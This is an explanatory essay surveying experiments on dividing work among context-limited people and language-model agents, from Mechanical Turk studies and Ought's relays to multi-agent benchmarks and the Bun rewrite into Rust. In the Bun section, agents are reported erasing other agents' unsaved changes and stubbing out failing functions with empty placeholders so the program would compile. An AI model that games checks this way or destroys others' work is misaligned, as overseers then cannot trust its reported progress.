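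A Wikipedia reader who notices a wrong date, corrects it and never returns is perhaps the person most like a context-limited worker. Her edit is hardly larger than the microtasks that companies give to crowd workers, and she doesn't need to know who wrote the article or why. But she chose what to edit because she knew the date was wrong, and she could correct it only because somebody had already written the article. Researchers can't easily use the archives to find out how far people like her would get without regular authors, because the articles that never had any may also be the ones that hardly anybody wanted to write.

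## Direct tests of short, context-limited work by people

Wikipedia readers choose which corrections to make, whereas on Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon opened in 2005, employers choose the work. These employers, called requesters, post microtasks that take seconds or minutes and pay strangers a few cents for each. Most microtasks, such as labelling a photograph, don't depend on each other. Around 2010, researchers began to test whether such workers could also produce things whose parts have to fit together. Ought later ran experiments in which people had ten minutes to work on a problem or saw only one step of an argument.

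### Three jobs in place of one

Michael Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010) described *Soylent*, a word processor that sends paragraphs to workers on Mechanical Turk for shortening or proofreading. They estimated that about 30% of the work on such open-ended tasks was poor. Some workers did as little as possible, and one added a single character to a paragraph full of mistakes. Others did too much, like the worker who replaced one adjective with a list of ten.

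Bernstein and colleagues therefore split each edit into three jobs, a method they called find-fix-verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that seem too long, and the program keeps any passage that at least two marked. Five other workers each rewrite that passage. Five more workers, who wrote none of the versions, then vote to remove versions that contain errors or change the meaning. Separating the first two jobs prevents a lazy worker from choosing the easiest mistake and ignoring the rest.

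If 30% of rewrites are bad and the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are bad is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. However, the voters also have to recognise the good ones. Of 126 suggested cuts, 37 were ungrammatical. The voters accepted 18 of these and rejected 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, so they misjudged 26% of the suggestions. In a separate proofreading test, the workers found 33 of 49 errors and corrected 29 of those they found.

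The workers who rewrote a passage could see the whole paragraph, but they couldn't see how others were changing the rest of it. One technical sentence described two parts of a number and named each in brackets. One worker shortened the first half by cutting the name, and another shortened the second half by cutting the description. Either cut was reasonable alone, but together they made the sentence inconsistent. Each worker needed to know what the other had decided, so showing them more of the original text would not have prevented this.

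### An article made from single facts

In 2011, Aniket Kittur, Robert Kraut and two colleagues built CrowdForge, a system for dividing larger jobs among workers. It uses three kinds of step, named after similar steps in distributed computing. In a partition step, a worker divides the job, for example by listing the section headings of an article. In a map step, other workers each do a small piece, such as finding one fact for a heading. In a reduce step, a worker combines the pieces, for example by turning several facts into a paragraph.

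Kittur and his colleagues used CrowdForge to produce five articles about New York City, each from about 36 microtasks that cost $3.26 in total. They also paid eight people about the same amount to write a whole article each. Other workers rated the group articles 4.01 out of 5 on average and the individual ones 3.75, a barely statistically significant difference. The article on New York in the Simple English Wikipedia, which is written for people learning English, scored 3.95.

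These results show that people can make a readable article without anyone writing more than a paragraph of it. They are weaker evidence that the group could do something an individual couldn't. Someone paid three dollars for an article has little reason to spend long on it, and the individual articles were only about 60% as long as the group's. The sections of a travel guide also depend little on each other, so the program could put the paragraphs one after another. The outline was the exception, and one worker's bad outline spoiled an article because every later step depended on it.

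Kittur and his colleagues found that merging outlines was a partial remedy for bad ones. They asked 20 people to write outlines for an article about an oil spill, then asked 20 others to each merge three of these outlines. Raters comparing a merged outline with an original one chose the merged one 61% of the time. People could therefore improve a plan they hadn't made, at least when they could see several complete plans side by side.

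In a harder test, the researchers asked workers to turn a scientific paper about popularity in an artificial music market into a newspaper article. Reading the paper to find its main point was too large a task for one worker, so the researchers gave workers only the abstract and an example of what they wanted. Most workers captured the main point, that social influence helps determine which songs succeed. None mentioned another important finding, that it was hard to predict which songs would become popular. According to one of the paper's authors, many professional reporters had missed it too.

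The newspaper article required 262 contributions and cost about $100. The researchers had also worked out its structure with two journalists and tried several ways of dividing some of the parts. As with the pilots' speed card, people who understood the whole job did much of the thinking before the workers started.

### Workers who make the split themselves

In 2012, Anand Kulkarni, Matthew Can and Björn Hartmann tested whether workers could do this planning too. Their system, Turkomatic, let a worker either do a job or divide it into smaller jobs for others, who had the same choice. Turkomatic is much closer to a question tree than CrowdForge is, because no designer decides the steps in advance.

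Without supervision, the workers' plans were only partly successful. They improved substantially when the requester watched the plan develop and made changes. Suppose someone asks for a plan for a weekend away with a baby, and a worker divides the job into "find a hotel" and "find a restaurant". The next worker may choose a hotel that doesn't accept children. The requester can quickly correct this because she knows the baby is coming. In a question tree, the worker who wrote the sub-question would have to notice, when she read the answer, that she hadn't mentioned the baby.

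*The Knowledge Accelerator* (2016) describes a system meant to produce a coherent overview entirely from small contributions, with nobody keeping the whole in mind. Kittur and his colleagues thought that reliance on a few people with that overall view limited even Wikipedia. The system answered questions such as how to unclog a bathroom drain (Carnegie Mellon University, 2016), and it did well in comparisons with leading web pages on the same subjects. This is encouraging for factored cognition, since advice on a drain has to make sense as a whole. But the answers already existed on the web, and the workers had only to find, select and arrange them. The researchers had also designed the system that coordinated the workers.

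Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine argued in 2017 that no fixed sequence of steps can be enough for complex work. They studied 22 people in six teams who developed websites by following such sequences. The sequences helped people coordinate, but often prevented them from changing the plan when they learned something new. For example, a programmer may discover that a design is impractical after the designer has finished her part and left.

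These were case studies, so we can't tell from them how much better the teams would have done with more freedom. The argument also applies less to a question tree, because a worker can read one answer before she decides what to ask next. But a worker further down who realises she was asked the wrong question can't change the plan herself. She can only say so in her answer and hope the worker above asks a better one.

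### The same job whole and in pieces

In the studies so far, dividing the job also meant giving it to several people. In *Break It Down*, published in 2015, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues separated these two changes by having one person do all the pieces. They gave 110 people one of three jobs, which each person did both whole and in pieces:

- Add up ten prices on a receipt, or add them one at a time to a running total.
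- Sort seven lines by how many odd numbers each contained, or compare two lines at a time.
- Write down 30 seconds of speech, or write down five short parts of it.

People made fewer errors when a task was split into small pieces, and 77% preferred working that way. One likely reason for the drop in errors is that splitting the task made people write down intermediate results they would otherwise have kept in their heads. Splitting slowed adding and sorting but did not reliably slow transcription, perhaps because people pause a recording anyway when they transcribe it.

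Cheng and colleagues also interrupted some of the work with short sums. The interruptions slowed people who were adding up a whole receipt but had little effect on people who were adding one price at a time. This resembles the watchmaker Hora's advantage, although the evidence for it was weak across all three jobs.

The experiment supports the idea that small steps make people more accurate, provided somebody knows the right steps. For these tasks the right steps are obvious, and a person adding the next price needs to know only the total so far. The participants also never had to understand a stranger's work, because anyone writing down the third part of a story had already heard the first two.

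### Ten minutes on a programming problem

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested relays in which a different person continued the work every ten minutes. It recruited 103 programmers to solve problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. The first player read the problem and began writing notes and code. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of this before took over. The relay ended when somebody found the right answer, which the website could check.

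The players started 40 problems and solved four. One of the four shows that people can sometimes build quickly on the work of strangers. Another problem counted as unsolved even though 13 attempts produced an answer that was off by only about one in the eighth decimal place.

Ought concluded only that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than one person working alone. It warned against concluding that they were far worse, because it had made no rigorous comparison. One person would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for a problem. The players spent a total of 48 hours, an average of 72 minutes per problem, but 15 of the 40 relays had five players or fewer. Many relays therefore stopped before they had used as much time as one person might have needed.

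The players' accounts are more informative than the success rate. As in a hospital handover, much depended on what the previous person had written down. One player recalled problems with ten pages of notes that took him the whole ten minutes to read and gave no clear next step. He made the most progress when someone had left a job he could do without understanding the rest of the problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On some problems, players had to spend whole turns tidying the notes for later players.

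The longest relay had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours in all and didn't find the answer. The problem was to count numbers in which neighbouring digits always differ by one and every digit from 0 to 9 appears, such as 9876543210. The program had to record which digits a number contained, but one line failed to record the first digit, and this mistake remained until the end. The program would therefore have rejected 9876543210, because its only 9 comes first.

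Ought thought the size of the problem made the bug hard to find in ten minutes, but a test that requires very little context could have revealed it. There is exactly one ten-digit number of this kind, so a player could have run the program on ten-digit numbers alone, expecting a count of one, and should have got zero. The relay's failure is therefore weak evidence that short-term workers can't find such bugs, and better evidence that they may not think of the right test while trying to understand the code. Ought suggested that players might develop better strategies with experience, and testing small cases is one they could have adopted.

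The relay also didn't strictly test isolation, because every player could read the original problem and everything others had written. They lacked only the time to take it in. A question tree might do better by hiding most of this material, as long as someone had chosen the right part to show.

### Judging an argument one step at a time

In 2020, William Saunders and colleagues at Ought reported an experiment in which people worked in isolation. Someone who had read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert, whom Ought called an expert, wrote a claim about it that was either very probably true or very probably false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert chose quotations from the review to rebut that case.

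The case took the form of a claim tree. In a one-level tree, quotations directly support the main claim, while in a two-level tree they support several smaller claims, which together support the main one. For example, the main claim might be that a reviewer admired a film's ending, and a smaller claim that he found the last scene moving.

Each judge saw only one step, and none saw the review. Some saw a smaller claim with its quotations and rebuttals, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim, the smaller claims and any rebuttals, and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true, assuming the smaller claims were.

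Ought turned these estimates into a verdict using weakest-link scoring, which accepts a claim only if every step passes. It used this rule because an argument for a false claim should contain at least one bad step, and judges need to find only one. But the rule also makes it easy to reject true claims. If judges wrongly reject each good step 10% of the time, independently, a true claim with four good steps passes 66% of the time (0.9^4), and one with 20 passes 12% of the time.

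Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 claim trees, each of which it also tested with one level and as a bare claim without evidence:

| | Bare claim | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

(The first two columns include two further trees, which brings their totals to 51.)

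Judges who saw only the claim did little better than guessing. With two levels, the method accepted only one false claim, but it also rejected more than half of the true ones. Calling every claim false would have given the right answer about 51% of the time, so the judges extracted only a little information from their single steps.

Even 0.69 is probably too high. At least four people judged each step, and their estimates varied widely. Ought had to decide how to combine the estimates and how high the result had to be for a step to pass. It chose these settings after seeing the data, separately for each kind of tree. The best settings for two-level trees gave almost all the weight to the lowest estimate for each step, so one sceptical judge could usually cause the whole claim to be rejected. With two other settings that Ought listed, accuracy was 0.59 and 0.55. The results also don't show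 that two levels were better than one.

### Evidence that a short quotation can't carry

The judges' mistakes help explain why such a simple task was hard. For example, two quotations supported the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. One called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents", and the other described the film as being about "slumming brats". The reviewer was making fun of immature adults, and other remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. But someone who saw only the two quotations could reasonably conclude that the activists were teenagers.

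Ought described the general pattern with probabilities. Let S be the claim, q a short quotation and t the whole text. The quotation alone makes the claim likely, and the text makes it very unlikely:

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A rebuttal could be only 200 characters long, but the correction was spread across a review that might have 5,000. Suppose, for illustration, that the quotation makes the claim 60% likely, or odds of 3 to 2 in its favour, and that the review contains four independent hints that the activists are adults, each of which halves the odds. A reader of the whole review reaches odds of about 0.09 to 1, or a probability of 9%. A judge who sees only one hint reaches odds of 0.75 to 1, or 43%. Her reasoning is sound, but she has too little evidence to reject the claim with confidence.

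Dividing the evidence differently might help, though adding more judges with the same extract wouldn't. Ought suggested that a rebuttal could be a claim in the rebutter's own words, with its own supporting quotations. The rebutter could then write that several remarks show the activists are adults, and other judges could check each remark separately. This would probably solve the problem with the activists, because their ages can be inferred from a short list of facts.

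It would also help when evidence is missing. In another tree, the false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread despite a ban in China. The supporting claims, that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread, were both true. But nothing showed that he was excited because of the politics, and what he admired was the film's artistic treatment of history. The rebutter could see this gap but had nothing to quote, since the reviewer never wrote that the politics weren't his reason.

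Tone is harder to divide. One film review has a paragraph about the small humiliations a decent woman suffers before she snaps. Readers learn little from any single sentence about whether the film is good, but the whole paragraph leaves a favourable impression. A reader can report that impression, and a judge who doesn't trust the report can read the paragraph herself. But if the impression builds up over a 500-page novel, no worker with 15 minutes can check it that way.

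### The defence that these tests came too early

People still hopeful about factored cognition can reply that Ought tested a very weak form of it. The trees had one or two levels, whereas the original thought experiment involves millions of workers. The judges had little training, and the relay players were mostly new to the game. A judge who sees 400 characters has far less context than one who can read for 15 minutes. Ought also traced many errors to causes it thought it could correct. It examined 12 true claims that the judges had rejected and found that mistakes by the tree builders contributed to eight of the rejections. In six, the evidence was too indirect for a small tree.

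This is a reasonable defence against anyone who takes the results as proof that thought can't be divided, but a less convincing reason to expect larger trees to succeed. To accept 80% of true claims in a tree with 20 steps under weakest-link scoring, judges would have to accept about 98.9% of good steps without also accepting the bad ones. Ought's judges disagreed too much for that, though simpler steps might make judges more reliable.

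The experiment was also easier than Ought's original problem. The experts chose claims that suited trees with two levels, and most of the conclusions were close to what the text said. More importantly, people who had read the whole review divided each argument into a tree, and the judges only had to evaluate it. Training the judges and adding levels wouldn't show whether context-limited workers could build the tree themselves, a task at which Turkomatic's unsupervised workers only partly succeeded.

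Ought made a prediction that could have tested the defence. It expected that a tree with five levels would eventually be able to judge more claims reliably than a tree with two, and that the method would work for whole collections of books. Evans (2020) announced the results on an online forum in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai commented that they didn't seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the further experiments. The project's list of publications on Ought's website has no later experiment with people, and the next items are tools from 2022 for writing programs that combine calls to language models. Ought may have changed direction for reasons unrelated to these results, but it left the prediction about deeper trees untested on people.

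## Direct tests of divided work by language-model agents

Ought's prediction about deeper trees would be expensive to test on people but fairly cheap to test on AI. A language-model agent is an AI language model that works in steps and can use tools such as web search. It can process only a limited span of text at once, called its context window.

Agents allow a more controlled test than people do. A person who judges one step of an argument may remember the previous step she saw, whereas a new copy of an agent starts with only the text the experimenter provides. The copies also have the same abilities, like the workers in Ought's thought experiment. And an experimenter can let a single agent use as many tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes) as a whole team uses in total, so that the team doesn't do better only because it did more work.

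Early tests are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, for example, OpenAI used versions of its model GPT-3 to summarise novels by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries. Those models were so weak that we can learn little from their failures about whether thought can be divided.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

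- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the task among workers, who report to it but not to each other.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator, and its workers can also talk to each other.

The centralised team is the most like a question tree, though with only one level of workers. Kim and colleagues tested nine models on six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. They gave teams and single agents the same token budget, an average of 4,800 per attempt. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate:

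| Task | Single agent's success | Independent agents | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Crafting objects in a game | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

In financial analysis, centralised teams raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%. To study a merger, for example, one agent could read the news, another could read the companies' official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. These jobs hardly depend on each other, so the coordinator only has to combine the findings.

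Crafting an object in Minecraft is different because each step depends on the last. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check which materials were available, and a third to do the crafting. Looking up the recipe took only an instant, and checking the materials was unnecessary because every agent could already see them. The team spent much of its budget on messages about a task that needed only three actions.

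This is good evidence that dividing a task poorly wastes effort, but weak evidence that agents can't divide the work of crafting a wall. With a fixed budget, each agent in a team can do less thinking, whereas Ought wanted to know what people could achieve if effort were unlimited. The experiment also didn't limit context very strictly. Kim and colleagues describe systems in which every agent starts with a specification of the task, but many workers in a question tree would never see the original question.

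The average change across all tasks and all four kinds of team was only −0.3%. Hybrid teams talked more than centralised ones, taking 60% more turns, but succeeded slightly less often. This fits the earlier finding that debating agents can do without many of the links between them.

### Errors, thresholds and a modest fit

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. They attribute the difference to the coordinator, which can check the workers' answers before combining them. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not of how often the agents were wrong. Across all the tasks, independent agents failed 63% of the time, about 1.2 times as often as single agents (53%). Centralised teams failed 54% of the time.

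Adding agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded on about 45% of tasks, probably because coordination still uses some of a team's resources when there are few failures left to prevent. But 45% isn't a reliable boundary. Debating teams did 5.6% better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, while centralised teams did worse than single agents at computer administration, where single agents succeeded only 34.4% of the time.

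The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than Kim and colleagues suggest. If there is a threshold, the effect of adding agents must depend on how well one agent does alone. Their evidence for this dependence was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for testing many effects. The related result that remained significant shows only that teams tend to do better on tasks where single agents also do better.

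Their full statistical model explained about 37% of the variation in success on data it had not been fitted to (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, which used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached an R² of 0.360, so detailed measurements of how the agents coordinated added very little. The full model picked the best arrangement in 87% of new cases, but these came from the same sets of tasks used to fit it.

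The strongest models in the main experiment were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Newer models would score above 45% on more of these tasks, so if the threshold holds, they should gain less from working in teams. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment with models from late 2026 yet.

### A million moves without a mistake

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) restricted context much more severely. They used the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle Zhang and Norman gave their students, but with 20 disks instead of three objects. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more.

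Meyerson and colleagues assigned each agent a single move. The agent received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the program passed both to the next agent.

Small steps alone would not have been enough. If mistakes are independent, agents that are right 99% of the time would complete 100 steps only 37% of the time (0.99^100) and would practically never complete a million. Meyerson and colleagues therefore had several copies answer each step, and kept asking until one answer was ahead of every other by k votes. If each copy is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right one wins with probability:

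1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

When p is 99%, increasing the required lead by one vote makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely:

| Required lead | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,048,575 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | 37% | practically 0 |
| 2 | 99.0% | practically 0 |
| 3 | 99.99% | 34% |
| 4 | over 99.99% | 98.9% |

Reaching a lead of four votes takes only about four answers per step on average, because nearly all the copies agree. The required lead grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting therefore largely resolves the earlier concern about a tree of 1,000 workers who are each right 99% of the time. If each step requires a lead of three votes, the chance that all 1,000 results are right is 99.9%.

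Voting takes little computation here because the pieces are small. An agent that made 1,000 moves at a time would get them all right about 4 times in 100,000, so its copies would hardly ever agree on a correct sequence. Dividing the work gives the agents more chances to make a mistake, but it also makes each mistake much easier to correct by vote.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model, and required a lead of three votes. The system made every move correctly. This is strong evidence that workers with almost no context can complete an enormous task, at least when every worker knows the method and the current position contains everything else they need.

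The result shows little about whether such workers could have found the method. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately supplied it to separate carrying out a plan from inventing one, and a short computer program could have produced the same moves. In preliminary tests, they also had agents repeatedly split a long multiplication into two simpler problems and vote on which split to use. They call the results promising, and this task is much closer to Ought's example of 351 × 5019. But people have known good ways to split a multiplication for centuries, so a model's training data probably includes many descriptions of them.

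### More agents or more tokens

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic described a research assistant in which a lead agent divides a search among other agents and combines what they find. Anthropic reported that a team led by its model Claude Opus 4, with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 alone on an internal test. In one example, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the task was to name the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided the task and found them, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

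Some of this advantage probably came from doing more work. According to the figures Willison quotes, Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its teams about 15 times as many. Aktagon's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's account, reports that token use explained 80% of the differences in performance on tests of web browsing. Kim's centralised teams, which had no larger budget than a single agent, gained only 0.2% on web research. The two experiments used different questions and models, so we can't subtract one result from the other. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had a language model grade the answers.

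Ought would not have objected to the extra tokens. If a team can read far more than fits in one context window, division lets it do something a single agent could not do in one go. But finding the board members of several companies involves independent lookups, since an agent can find one company's board without knowing who sits on another's. Anthropic warned that teams were not a good fit for tasks in which the agents must share the same context or depend heavily on each other, and that most programming had fewer parts that agents could work on at the same time than research did.

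A team of agents may be unnecessary when its members already share everything. Xiaoxiao Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, replaced small teams with one agent that had written instructions for each member's job. On school mathematics problems, the single agent broke each problem into steps, solved it and checked the result, work that the team had divided among three agents. The single agent was 92% accurate on these problems, compared with 94% for the team, and 88% accurate on questions that required combining facts, compared with 84% for the team. It used an average of 54% fewer tokens across three kinds of task.

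These were easy tests with an old model, GPT-4o mini, and the third checked only whether code followed the rules of its language. Li also explains that one agent can't faithfully replace a team whose members have private information or must answer independently. A question tree has private workspaces, and voting requires independent answers, so the result is stronger evidence against many ordinary agent teams than against Ought's design.

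A single agent with many skills also has to choose the right one. Li tested collections of 5 to 200 skills and found that agents chose well up to a certain number, after which their accuracy fell sharply, especially if the skills were similar. Sorting the skills into groups helped. An agent using a question tree with a long directory of notes could have the same problem, even if it has time to read every entry.

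### Translating a program that already worked

In 2026, a large team of agents did handle a programming job, though one with unusually clear pieces. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the 535,496 lines of code in Bun, a set of tools for running and testing JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, used an early version of Claude Fable 5. He works at Anthropic, which owns both the model and Bun.

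The existing program defined most of the pieces, because each of its 1,448 Zig files would become a Rust file. Before the translation began, Sumner spent about three hours working out rules with the model, which wrote them in a guide. Other agents traced how the program used memory and recorded the results in a table for later agents. Sumner then tried the process on three files. Growney's vice-president also had to plan, for an hour, before she could divide her report.

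Up to about 64 agents worked at once. After they translated the files, Rust's compiler produced about 16,000 error messages, which became a list of small jobs. Bun's existing tests then showed which parts still behaved wrongly. These tests contain more than a million checks, and the agents could use them without translating them because they are written in another language. All the tests passed after 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. Sumner thinks the same job would have taken three engineers about a year, but nobody tried that or gave a single agent the same budget.

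Within about two minutes of starting on all the files, some agents had set aside or erased changes that others had not yet saved, so Sumner had to forbid certain commands. Later, when he asked for every part of the program to compile, agents replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. Like the novice sailor who marked the wrong point on the chart, they followed the apparent request but missed its purpose. Sumner noticed because he was watching the whole project, and he changed the instructions to reviewers.

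Some reviewers needed much less context. In Sumner's examples, a reviewing agent saw only the changed lines and had instructions to assume they were wrong. One noticed that the new code would release memory that another part of the program was still using. It could find this mistake without knowing what the rest of Bun did, because the rule about memory is the same in any program.

The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the developers later fixed. In one, an agent set a temporary limit of 64, where the original value was 2,048 in some cases, and noted that a later stage would replace it. Nobody did, and large projects exceeded the limit. Neither the tests nor the reviewers caught the fault. Willison (2026) found Rust files from the new version inside Anthropic's widely used programming assistant. This confirms that people are using the new version, but it doesn't show how many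 faults remain.

Bun is therefore impressive evidence that a large team of agents can carry out work that has been divided well, but weaker evidence that agents can divide it themselves, since people had spent years writing the original program and its tests. Anyone who wants a new program must first decide what its parts are and how to tell whether they work.

### Shared mistakes and cheap reading

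Copies of one model learned from the same text, so they may all make the same mistake. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by asking for 10,000 randomly chosen moves twice, and no move was wrong both times. In the full run, however, two copies got the same move wrong more often than chance would predict, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced these shared errors by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, which were often signs of faulty reasoning. They suggest that rewording the question or using different models could also help.

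Voting lowers accuracy when most copies make the same mistake. If each copy has a 40% chance of giving the right answer and otherwise gives the same wrong one, requiring a lead of three votes lowers the chance of choosing the right answer to 23%. People's mistakes can also coincide, but Kosinski's puzzle-solvers at least had different educations and experience. Copies of an agent lack that variety, as does HCH, which consists of copies of one person.

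Agents also read far faster than people. In the Bun project, they read about 78 billion tokens and wrote 690 million, or more than 100 tokens read for each one written. Much of that reading was of the same text again, which cost less. A person who joins a project for ten minutes doesn't have time to read ten pages of notes, as Ought's relay players discovered, but an agent can read them in seconds.

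Limiting context can still help an agent concentrate, and Meyerson and colleagues argue that agents with narrow jobs would be easier to inspect and less able to cooperate in doing harm. But the judges in Ought's experiment misunderstood the film about activists partly because they saw two quotations instead of the whole review. An agent could easily read the whole review, and in the HiddenBench experiments agents used scattered facts well once they had them. Designers who withhold such text from an agent to make it safer would have to accept some mistakes of this kind.
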